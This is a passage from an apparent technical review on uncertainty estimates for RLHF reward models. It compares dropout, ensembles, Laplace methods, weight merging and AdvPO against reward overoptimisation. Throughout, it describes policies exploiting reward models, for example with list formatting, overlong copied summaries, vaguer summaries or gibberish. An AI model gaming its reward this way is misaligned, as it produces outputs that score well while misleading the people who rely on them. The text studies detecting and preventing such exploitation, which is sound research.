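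The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough. This seems doubtful, because much of the improvement may come from reducing sampling noise, and little of that noise remains at 42 members. For normally distributed predictions, the estimated variance is typically off by about 100% with three members and about 22% with 42. Giving the members different halves of the data made no significant difference.

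They also tried active learning with human labels. At each step, the algorithm rated 16 random comparisons and requested the label for the one rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most was not significantly better than choosing at random. Choosing the one whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5 was not significantly better either, probably because that favours pairs on which people themselves disagree.

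The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. A reward model's probabilities can therefore be right on average even when its epistemic uncertainty is a poor guide to where it is wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the good calibration figures in *RewardUQ*.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the model learned in pretraining, which also leaves the members little room to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models, or building uncertainty into pretraining, "e.g. via dropout". Developers, however, mostly pretrain without dropout. Using dropout in pretraining also differs from leaving it on while training or scoring with a reward model, which would affect only the last and smallest part of what the network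 learns.

Their results come only from summarisation, which they warn may be unusually unfavourable to active learning. The study didn't test dropout. But dropout masks applied to one reward model give copies at least as closely related as ensemble members fine-tuned from one language model, so there is little reason to expect dropout to do better in this respect.

### Dropout on unfamiliar data

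Reward exploitation usually involves unfamiliar responses, so uncertainty estimates also need to be tested on data that differ from the training data. Researchers first did this with other kinds of networks. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used a large benchmark of classification problems to measure how accuracy and calibration change under such shifts. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, says that deep ensembles clearly beat MC dropout on out-of-distribution examples in the original work on ensembles. It also mentions a 2018 study that combined several dropout networks for active learning because a single one tended to collapse onto a narrow set of predictions.

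MC dropout does not always perform worse than an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. It compared MC dropout, with a learned dropout rate for each layer, against an ensemble of ten networks. The dropout uncertainty bands contained the true result in all five held-out simulations and required one training run instead of ten, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. The study describes these bands as conservative, and wider bands are more likely to contain the true result. It also attributes the success partly to the problem having only a few design variables and a smooth response to them. The space of possible answers to a prompt has neither property.

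Recent tests on language models are closer to the reward-model case. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with LoRA adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on harder school and university subjects. Their dropout version used a rate of 0.1 in the adapters and averaged the predictions from ten masks, while their ensemble averaged those from ten separately trained adapters. Their Laplace version was Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA. They also included temperature scaling as a baseline, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on validation data.

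The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics.

| Model size | Plain fine-tuning | MC dropout | Ensemble | Laplace | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 30.6 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| 4 billion | 25.7 | 25.1 | 23.2 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
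| 8 billion | 21.8 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 20.8 | 20.2 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 10.9 |

Dropout made almost no difference. On average it reduced the error by 0.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the ensemble and 9.0 for Laplace. At 1.7 billion parameters it did slightly better than the ensemble, but both were close to plain fine-tuning.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report a similar pattern for Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters. They trained on the same science questions and tested on computer science, engineering, law and health. Averaged over the four subjects, the calibration error was 35.5 points for plain fine-tuning, 35.0 for dropout, 30.7 for an ensemble of three snapshots from a single training run, and 17.2 for a Laplace approximation over all the adapter weights. This Laplace version reduced the error far more than dropout for nearly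 the same inference compute, which they estimate at about 4.4 times that of a plain model for Laplace and about 4 times for dropout with four masks.

Restricting the Laplace approximation to the last layer gave results that depended on the measure. Its calibration error on the four subjects was 34.3 points, hardly better than dropout's, which fits the worry that a last layer can't detect problems in the features it receives. But on the average negative log probability of the correct answer, it did about as well as the full version and far better than dropout. This matters for reward models because a Bayesian last layer takes much less compute than Laplace over all the adapters.

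### What calibration leaves out

Dropout had a small effect in the tests by Samplawski and colleagues, plausibly because their masks act only on the small adapters and so hardly change the answer. A developer who followed TRL's 2025 example, which has the same adapter dropout rate, and left dropout on at scoring time would probably see a very small spread too. Dropout throughout the network would change the output more, which could help or hurt.

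A method can do well on this test without detecting that a question is unfamiliar. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every question, yet it gave the lowest error at four of the five model sizes. These models were overconfident almost everywhere on the new subjects, so anything that lowered confidence overall helped. Samplawski and colleagues make a related criticism of such benchmarks. They argue that fine-tuning barely improves the answers, which depend mostly on what the model already knew, so the results are weak evidence about methods that model uncertainty in the fine-tuned weights.

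An overall correction of this kind wouldn't help a reward model much, because dividing all its scores by 2 leaves every best-of-n winner unchanged. For best-of-n, it matters which responses are suspicious, and a method could rank them correctly even if it is poorly calibrated on average.

Two other experiments by Samplawski and colleagues come closer to this. In one, they added increasing amounts of noise to medical images and looked at the questions the models then got wrong. Models with plain fine-tuning remained confident in their wrong answers, while those using Laplace or one of three newer Bayesian methods became much more uncertain. They don't name dropout among the methods that had this effect. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

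The other experiment was active learning on a task of matching plots to equations. Each model started with ten labelled examples and received ten more per round. For the dropout models, the new examples were those on which the masks disagreed most, so the spread determined which examples were added. Dropout performed about as well as one of the newer Bayesian methods, and every Bayesian method except Laplace assigned higher probability to the correct answers than plain fine-tuning did. Laplace may have failed because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

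This is the best result for dropout in these comparisons, and it conflicts with the failure of active learning that Gleave and Irving reported. One difference is how much the model knew at the start. Fine-tuning greatly raised accuracy on the plots task, so a well-chosen example could teach the model something new. Another is that the plain models chose examples by the entropy of their predictions, whereas Gleave and Irving compared their methods with random choice. Averaging over masks may also have improved the predictions regardless of which examples the models requested.

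The benefits of Bayesian methods shrank as training data increased. The 14-billion-parameter model was tested on common-sense reasoning and scored by the average negative log probability of the correct answer, where lower is better. After 160 training examples, the score was 2.53 for both plain fine-tuning and dropout, 1.72 for the ensemble and 0.62 for Laplace. After 10,234 examples, all four were between 0.29 and 0.33. Reward models usually train on more pairs than that, so the choice of method may matter little on text similar to those pairs, though it could still matter on other text.

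### Responses that only an optimiser finds

The preference benchmarks consist mostly of responses that people or language models wrote in the ordinary way, so they include few of the responses that an optimised policy produces but an ordinary model would almost never write. This further limitation may be the most serious one for studying reward exploitation.

Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary responses contains a certain exploit. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs has 6,000 responses and would more likely than not contain no examples, so an uncertainty method could miss the exploit every time without lowering its benchmark score. But best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 would include the exploit among its samples on about 10% of prompts, and reinforcement learning could make it the policy's usual answer.

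*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* found evidence that responses that exploit a reward model differ from ordinary ones. It compared them with responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, using compressed features inside a reward model. The exploiting responses were statistical outliers, far enough from the rest that the study uses the size of the deviation to indicate how severe the exploitation is. A benchmark made of ordinary responses contains few such outliers, so it mostly tests uncertainty on responses unlike them.

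The benchmarks could also understate how well a method works. Gleave and Irving mention that earlier language models, trained against a reward model, learned to write gibberish that scored highly. Gibberish may be easier to flag than a subtly wrong summary, so a method with a correlation of 0.36 on ordinary pairs might do better on it. A fluent answer with an invented citation may be harder to flag. We can't tell from results on ordinary pairs how well a method would do in either case.

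*RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, arguing that reinforcement learning introduces so many other variables that measuring uncertainty in isolation is a more reliable foundation. That makes sense for comparing many methods with little compute, but the test data has to include responses from an overoptimised policy. Researchers could save such responses, have people or a gold reward model judge them, and check whether the overrated ones have the highest uncertainty. This test would come close to measuring what a developer wants to know about an audit pass that never affects the reward. It would not be enough for an uncertainty penalty, because the policy would then optimise against the uncertainty estimate too.

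## Optimisation experiments with ensembles of reward models

A policy trained against one reward model can exploit any of that model's errors, but a policy trained against five can fully exploit only the errors that all five share. Researchers have been testing how much this helps since 2023. Unlike fixed benchmarks, their experiments include responses from policies trained hard enough to exploit the scores. The early experiments used reward models of at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

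### Five reward models and a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles instead of single proxies. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. In a second version of the data, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

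Each ensemble had five proxies, usually with 44 million parameters each. They started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose four proxies score a response 3 and the fifth scores it 8. The mean is 4, the minimum is 3, and the variance-penalised score is 2 with λ = 0.5. A second response that all five score 3.5 would rank below the first under the mean but above it under the minimum and the variance-penalised score.

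The best-of-n sampling experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance eliminated overoptimisation, but taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

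Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was lower.

Part of the benefit probably comes from averaging out noise that individual proxies memorised, rather than from detecting unfamiliar responses. The proxies made five passes over data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, so each had plenty of opportunity to memorise different noise. This would explain why the gain was so much larger with noisy labels. But the mean alone did not prevent overoptimisation with noisy labels, so information about disagreement also helped. Ensembles of four did about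 as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

### Disagreement rises as the policy trains

Coste and colleagues also recorded the variance across the five proxies during PPO. When the policy maximised the mean score, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. A warning signal should rise like this as the policy moves away from the proxies' training data.

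With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty worked as intended, but low disagreement at the end of such a run is weak evidence that the responses are good, because training has selected for responses on which the reward models agree.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same trend with human preference data. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak.

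These are averages over many responses. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error on individual ordinary pairs, and we can't tell from a rising average whether the correlation is stronger on the responses of an optimised policy.

### Different pretraining runs

For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues used 25 reward models from five pretraining runs to compare two kinds of ensemble. The five members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The five members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different pretraining run.

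Their best-of-n results show that comparing reward models from the same pretraining run misses much of the overstatement in their scores. The 3-billion-parameter reward models gave unselected Reddit summaries an average score of 0.67. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own choices 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored those choices 2.63, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. The overstatement was therefore 0.53 points when measured against models from other runs, but only 0.25 when measured against models from the same run. At the two smaller sizes, the gap with models from the same run was less than 30% of the gap with models from other runs.

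The table compares policies optimised against each type of ensemble. A larger, 11-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned on the same human preferences, scored the results. The win rates measure how often a response selected with 3-billion-parameter reward models scored higher than one from the original policy. The last two columns give the average scores of policies trained by reinforcement learning with 220-million-parameter reward models, at two strengths of the KL penalty.

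| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 | Summaries, RL with λ = 0.03 | Summaries, RL with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% | −0.39 | −1.19 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% | −0.34 | −0.82 |
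| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Using different pretraining runs helped in every column. Subtracting the standard deviation helped much less. It slightly lowered all four best-of-n win rates, and in reinforcement learning it raised three of the four scores and lowered the other. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging the scores, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. This matters for dropout because the case for leaving it on depends on the spread of the scores.

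All five rows also got worse when the KL penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01, so even the pretrain ensemble overoptimised. Overoptimisation was much rarer with larger reward models, according to the fine-tuned judge. A second judge, a general language model not trained on the preference data, found more reward exploitation. The fine-tuned judge learned from the same preferences as the reward models, so it can share their mistakes.

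Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, perhaps because of their labels. They reversed labels at random, so the noise had no pattern for all the proxies to learn. Human labels can be systematically wrong, for example by favouring longer responses, and every reward model trained on them will tend to learn the same bias.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the optimised policies actually wrote. They found five changes that the ensembles failed to prevent:

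- On assistant answers, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the original post also roughly doubled.
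- News summaries became shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Those news summaries also contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

These were pretrain ensembles, the most diverse kind in the study. They used the mean score, but a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect, because the members all gave higher scores to responses with these changes.

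Average disagreement between reward models can rise without the models disagreeing about a particular exploit, and a penalty on disagreement discourages an exploit only if the exploit itself increases disagreement. Suppose every reward model adds 2 points for a list, and the standard deviation across models is 0.5 early in training and 1.5 later, whether or not the answer contains a list. Subtracting the standard deviation then lowers every score by 1 point more than it did early in training. The list version of an answer still scores 2 points more than the plain version, so the policy's incentive to write lists is unchanged.

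Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where the data support conflicting predictions. Far from the data, they can all continue the same trend and so agree. The researchers suggest that future work try methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data. They say MC dropout, which doesn't do this, may fail in the same way as ensembles.

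Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) follow that suggestion in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They train one network to predict both the reward and the next token in the preference data. They count a response as unsupported if it contains a token to which the network assigns zero probability, which in practice has to mean a very small probability. During reinforcement learning, they set the estimated value of such tokens to the minimum possible.

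To check whether this identifies untrustworthy scores, they compared responses from the training runs with the initial policy's answers to the same prompts. The proxy and gold reward models agreed on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of those with unsupported ones. The difference is large enough to be useful, but the proxy still ordered more than half of the unsupported pairs correctly, so many flags would be false alarms.

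Measuring distance from the data would probably not catch the lists either, because about one answer in twelve in the preference data was already a list. Training changed how often the policy wrote one. No uncertainty estimate for a single response can reveal that change, but a developer could find it by counting lists before and after training.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models need five times the memory and computation of one, so several groups have tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights. Sharing weights also makes the members more like the copies that dropout produces.

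*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs, each with three members built on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. One design uses three separate reward models, which need about 21 billion parameters in total. Another puts three scoring layers on one shared network, which adds only about 8,000 weights to a single reward model but makes every member use the same features. The intermediate design gives each member its own LoRA adapter and scoring layer.

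In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 responses, the separate models and the LoRA ensemble selected the best responses, as rated by GPT-4. The separate models would not fit in memory during PPO, and the LoRA ensemble did best there. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and those trained with shared features scored 4.20. Each score is uncertain by about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. As in the experiments with T5, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone.

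Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles were too homogeneous to give good uncertainty estimates. Their solution was to reward diversity during training. Each adapter contains a matrix A that reads from the network. They stack these matrices and maximise

nuclear norm of the stack / Frobenius norm of the stack,

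where the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two adapters each have a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 1.41. The ratio is therefore higher when the adapters read different information.

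Using diverse adapters instead of ordinary ones barely affected accuracy on held-out pairs, which stayed at 69.7% for the smaller reward model and rose from 71.0% to 72.0% for the larger. It had more effect on uncertainty during reinforcement learning. With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose steeply over the first 50 nats of divergence, while the policy was still producing good responses, which made those responses hard to distinguish from the overoptimised ones that came later. Uncertainty that rises as soon as the policy changes provides little information beyond the KL divergence. With diverse adapters, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training.

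A policy that maximised the mean score of the diverse ensemble overoptimised badly on Reddit summaries, but adding a penalty for disagreement, a multiple of the standard deviation subtracted from the mean, eliminated the overoptimisation in an experiment with four random seeds. This is the strongest result in favour of using the spread itself. But the experiment, like that of Coste and colleagues, used labels from a gold reward model, so it left out the systematic errors of human annotators. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty can penalise good responses too heavily when they are only slightly unfamiliar.

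Diverse weights don't guarantee useful disagreement. Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the members' average score, so two members with score gaps of 5 and −1 on a training pair give the same loss as two members with gaps of 2. The loss therefore doesn't train members to agree on familiar text, where their disagreement should stay low if it is to serve as a warning signal.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

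Another way to avoid the cost of an ensemble is to merge its members into one network. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from a shared pretrained model and average their weights:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the members' weights gives exactly the average of their scores if the scoring layer is linear and the features are fixed. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch usually produces a useless network. Averaging works after fine-tuning because the members' weights stay close enough that the networks on the straight line between two members are about as accurate as those two.

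On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the merged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Merging more members delayed overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Ramé and colleagues also argue that merging copes better with wrong labels than averaging scores does, because each run memorises wrong labels differently and averaging the weights mostly keeps what the runs have in common.

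Merging the reward models requires them to share a pretrained model, which rules out the different pretraining runs that helped most in the T5 experiments. The merged model also produces only one score, so information about how much the members disagree is lost. If three members would score one response −1, 2 and 5 and another 2, 2 and 2, the merged model may well give both about 2.

Scoring with dropout off makes a similar trade, giving up the spread for a steady score. In both cases the spread is still available for an audit. A developer who has trained six reward models to merge them could keep the originals and score 5% of the policy's responses with all six. (Ramé and colleagues even vary the dropout rate between runs as one source of diversity, so their reward models do train with dropout.)

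Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, extend merging by copying some layers of a language model eight times, training the copies as a mixture of experts that process different tokens, and then averaging them back into an ordinary reward model. During PPO, the versions with more active experts generally achieved higher gold scores than WARM and than ensembles of four reward models using any of the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested. The gold scores still peaked and then declined. Fu and Xue also trained the gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so the experiment can't detect biases in that data. They acknowledge that ensembles and merged models remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases.

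### Moving less where the reward models disagree

Recent work has also found another use for disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply the KL term for each response by the variance σ² of its reward:

r − σ² · log(π/π₀).

The policy can then move far from its starting point where the reward models agree, and has to stay closer where they don't.

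They tested this with GPT-2 as the policy and ten reward models of 2 billion parameters. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the new one, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The average quality was about the same, but 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty ended up worse than the model they started from, compared with 5% of those trained with the new one. Some of this reduction may reflect a different overall strength of the penalty, since the variance replaces a constant coefficient of 1.

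Banerjee and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which their ten reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings, gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may be a harmless offset for that prompt.

Their theory assumes that each score equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero and is independent across responses. This excludes the case where all ten models give lists a bonus, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to it.

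### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab, whose paper dates from August 2026, work out how much an ensemble can help when its members' errors are correlated. If each of J evaluators has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average score's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging reduces the error whenever ρ is below 1, but the variance never falls below ρσ² if ρ is positive. With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators bring it down to 0.6σ², and a million would bring it to 0.5σ². An equivalent way to put this is that the J evaluators are worth

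J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For five evaluators with ρ = 0.5, that is 1.67. In one test with real reward models from several families, four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

They also connect this to best-of-n sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and v is the variance of the average score's error, the winning response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

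√(2v · log n)

on average, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which response wins. Going from one evaluator to five with ρ = 0.5 lowers this bound by 23%. Raising n from 16 to 1,000 raises it by 58%, which more than cancels the improvement.

Their experiment on real responses used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, and 41% of the problems had at least one correct answer. On 120 test problems, the best single reward model selected a correct answer 7.5% of the time and the mean of all five 10.0%. The minimum and a penalty on disagreement both reached 10.8%, one more problem than the mean. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the mean. With so few correct answers, the test could not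 have detected a small benefit, but the result fits the T5 results, where averaging also produced most of the improvement.

### Dropout masks as an ensemble

We can treat ten dropout masks as an ensemble of ten reward models with correlated errors. The models share a pretraining run, preference data, a fine-tuning seed and trained weights, so any error of the full network that the masks don't remove is common to all ten. If the full network's error has a variance of 1 and each mask adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the correlation between the models' errors is 0.91, and the ten masks are equivalent to about 1.1 independent evaluators. The spread of their scores measures only the noise added by the masks, which has a variance of 0.1.

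In the T5 experiments, reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds missed between half and three quarters of the overstatement that other pretraining runs revealed. Dropout masks applied to one reward model have even more in common, so they seem likely to miss more. Scores under different masks would probably also be similar for lists and long summaries, which reward models overrated even when they came from different pretraining runs.

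This is an inference, since none of the experiments in this section measured the spread across dropout masks on an optimised policy's responses. It also may not always hold, because that spread measures how much a score depends on particular units, not whether another training run would have learned the same thing. If a few units produce the bonus for length, their contributions grow as summaries get longer, and removing one of them changes the score more. Dropout would then warn of an exploit on which separately trained reward models agree, as it did for the exaggerated feature in the earlier worked example. If the bonus is spread over thousands of units, the masks would hardly affect it.

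A direct test would require fairly few resources. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models with a dropout rate of 0.05, which prepared the models to run with dropout masks, and they released the 15 pretrained models. Someone could fine-tune reward models from these, train policies against them, and score summaries from before and after policy training under ten masks. If the spread of scores grew more on the long, copied summaries than on equally new summaries that people judged good, dropout would be detecting something that the ensembles missed.

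## Optimisation experiments with single-model uncertainty

An ensemble requires several reward models, and many developers have only one. Several groups have therefore derived an uncertainty penalty from a single reward model and tested whether the penalty still helps when best-of-n sampling or policy training optimises against that model. None of these penalties comes from dropout, but the results show what a single-model estimate can achieve and which problems a dropout estimate would share.

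### Laplace-LoRA under best-of-n

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace-LoRA method with a gold-model experiment. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the proxy 70 million.

The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and Yang and colleagues reused these responses for every value of n. For n = 100, for example, they averaged the winning response's gold score over all possible sets of 100. At n = 12,500 there is only one set per prompt, so the last point on each curve depends on just 1,000 winning responses.

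Without a penalty, the winners' gold score fell at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance improved it considerably. The two penalties did about equally well, though the variance may have been slightly better at smaller n.

Yang and colleagues also observe that the penalty lowered the winners' proxy scores most at large n, and take this as evidence that the uncertainty estimates work. This evidence is weak, because a random penalty would produce the same pattern. Choosing by anything other than the proxy score lowers the winner's proxy score, and the drop grows with n. The improvement in the gold score is much better evidence, since we would not expect a random penalty to pick out the overrated responses.

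An ensemble of proxies did much better than a single proxy without a penalty, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved the results further. But this ensemble simply averaged the proxies' scores. In a very similar experiment, Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n by penalising disagreement between the proxies, so it is unclear whether the Laplace penalty would improve an ensemble that already penalises disagreement.

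The paper's conclusion also reports that Laplace-LoRA gave the highest gold score in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the results section covers only best-of-n. Reinforcement learning is the harder test because it can lead a policy to write responses that it would almost never have written before, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses from the original policy.

### Does last-layer uncertainty rise with the error?

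Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the last-layer uncertainty √(zᵀM⁻¹z), tested it during reinforcement learning. They trained 7-billion-parameter proxy reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, for Reddit summaries and assistant conversations. They sampled each label using the gold model's Bradley-Terry probability, and also mislabelled 30% of the pairs. To provoke overoptimisation, they ran PPO without a KL penalty. Every ten steps, they saved the policy's responses and recorded the proxy score, gold score and uncertainty.

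On both tasks, the uncertainty was higher where the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger, and it generally rose as the two scores diverged during training. Zhang and colleagues compared this uncertainty with the disagreement among three reward models of 3 billion parameters each, which together are roughly the size of the single model. The ensemble's disagreement tracked the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five of these models instead of three didn't help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models had probably learned the preferences less well.

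This is the most direct evidence so far that an estimate from one reward model can warn of overoptimisation. However, the saved responses come from the whole run, and both the error and the uncertainty grew during it, so the number of training steps would also have correlated with the error. The trend doesn't show that the estimate can separate overrated responses from sound ones at the same stage of training.

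### One pessimistic reward for the whole policy

Most uncertainty penalties assume the worst about each response separately. Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), instead makes one pessimistic assumption about the scoring weights and applies it to the whole policy. Among all weights within a distance b of their trained values, it uses those that make the policy's responses score worst on average relative to a set of reference responses, such as those annotators preferred. The matrix M defines this distance, so the weights can move further in directions with little training data.

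Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the references. The reward for a response with features z is then

wᵀz − b · zᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO penalises responses for following the direction in which the policy is drifting, rather than for being unusual in any direction. Suppose b = 1 and the training data never covered one feature, so its entry in M is 1. The policy's responses average 2 higher than the references on this feature and match them on all others. A response with a value of 5 on the feature then loses 5 points of reward, while one with a value of −5 gains 5. Taking a separate worst case for each response would subtract at least 5 points from both.

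Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than separate penalties. This is because it averages the features before measuring their size, so deviations in opposite directions can cancel.

With gold-model labels, PPO's gold score eventually declined, but AdvPO prevented the decline and stayed closer to the original policy. The uncertainty of the responses remained stable under AdvPO but rose a lot under PPO.

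Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 conversation prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first policy won and lost.

| Comparison | Conversations, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
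|---|---|---|
| Separate last-layer penalties against PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Separate last-layer penalties against ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against separate last-layer penalties | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against ensemble penalty | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
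| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The simplest use of last-layer uncertainty, a separate penalty for each response, beat PPO on both tasks. It had 67 wins to PPO's 54 on conversations, which could easily be chance, and 50 to 30 on summaries, where chance is a less likely explanation.

AdvPO's large win over PPO on summaries came more from the reference responses than from the uncertainty estimates. Its lead shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also used the references, and AdvPO without them fell 57 points behind the full version. Good reference summaries give the policy information about quality that no uncertainty estimate contains.

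The choice of the final model also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the version with the highest reward on validation prompts, which is risky when the policy is exploiting the reward model. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stopping at a better moment. A developer could apply the same rule to ordinary PPO, using uncertainty only as a warning signal, without changing the reward.

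### Predicting the reward model's own features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity by training a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the features in an intermediate layer of the frozen reward model. They train it on the policy's ordinary responses to a set of prompts, without labels, and use its squared error on a new response as the uncertainty. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where agents often get a bonus for reaching situations that such a predictor gets wrong, but Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty.

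The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the predictor learned only from its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the prediction error on the same scale, combined them, and used the combined score to select answers with best-of-n. They tested this on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and reasoning tasks from many fields (BigBench-Hard). Accuracy depended only on whether the selected answer was correct. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

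| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Plain best-of-n overoptimised on all three benchmarks, catastrophically on BigBench-Hard. The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two.

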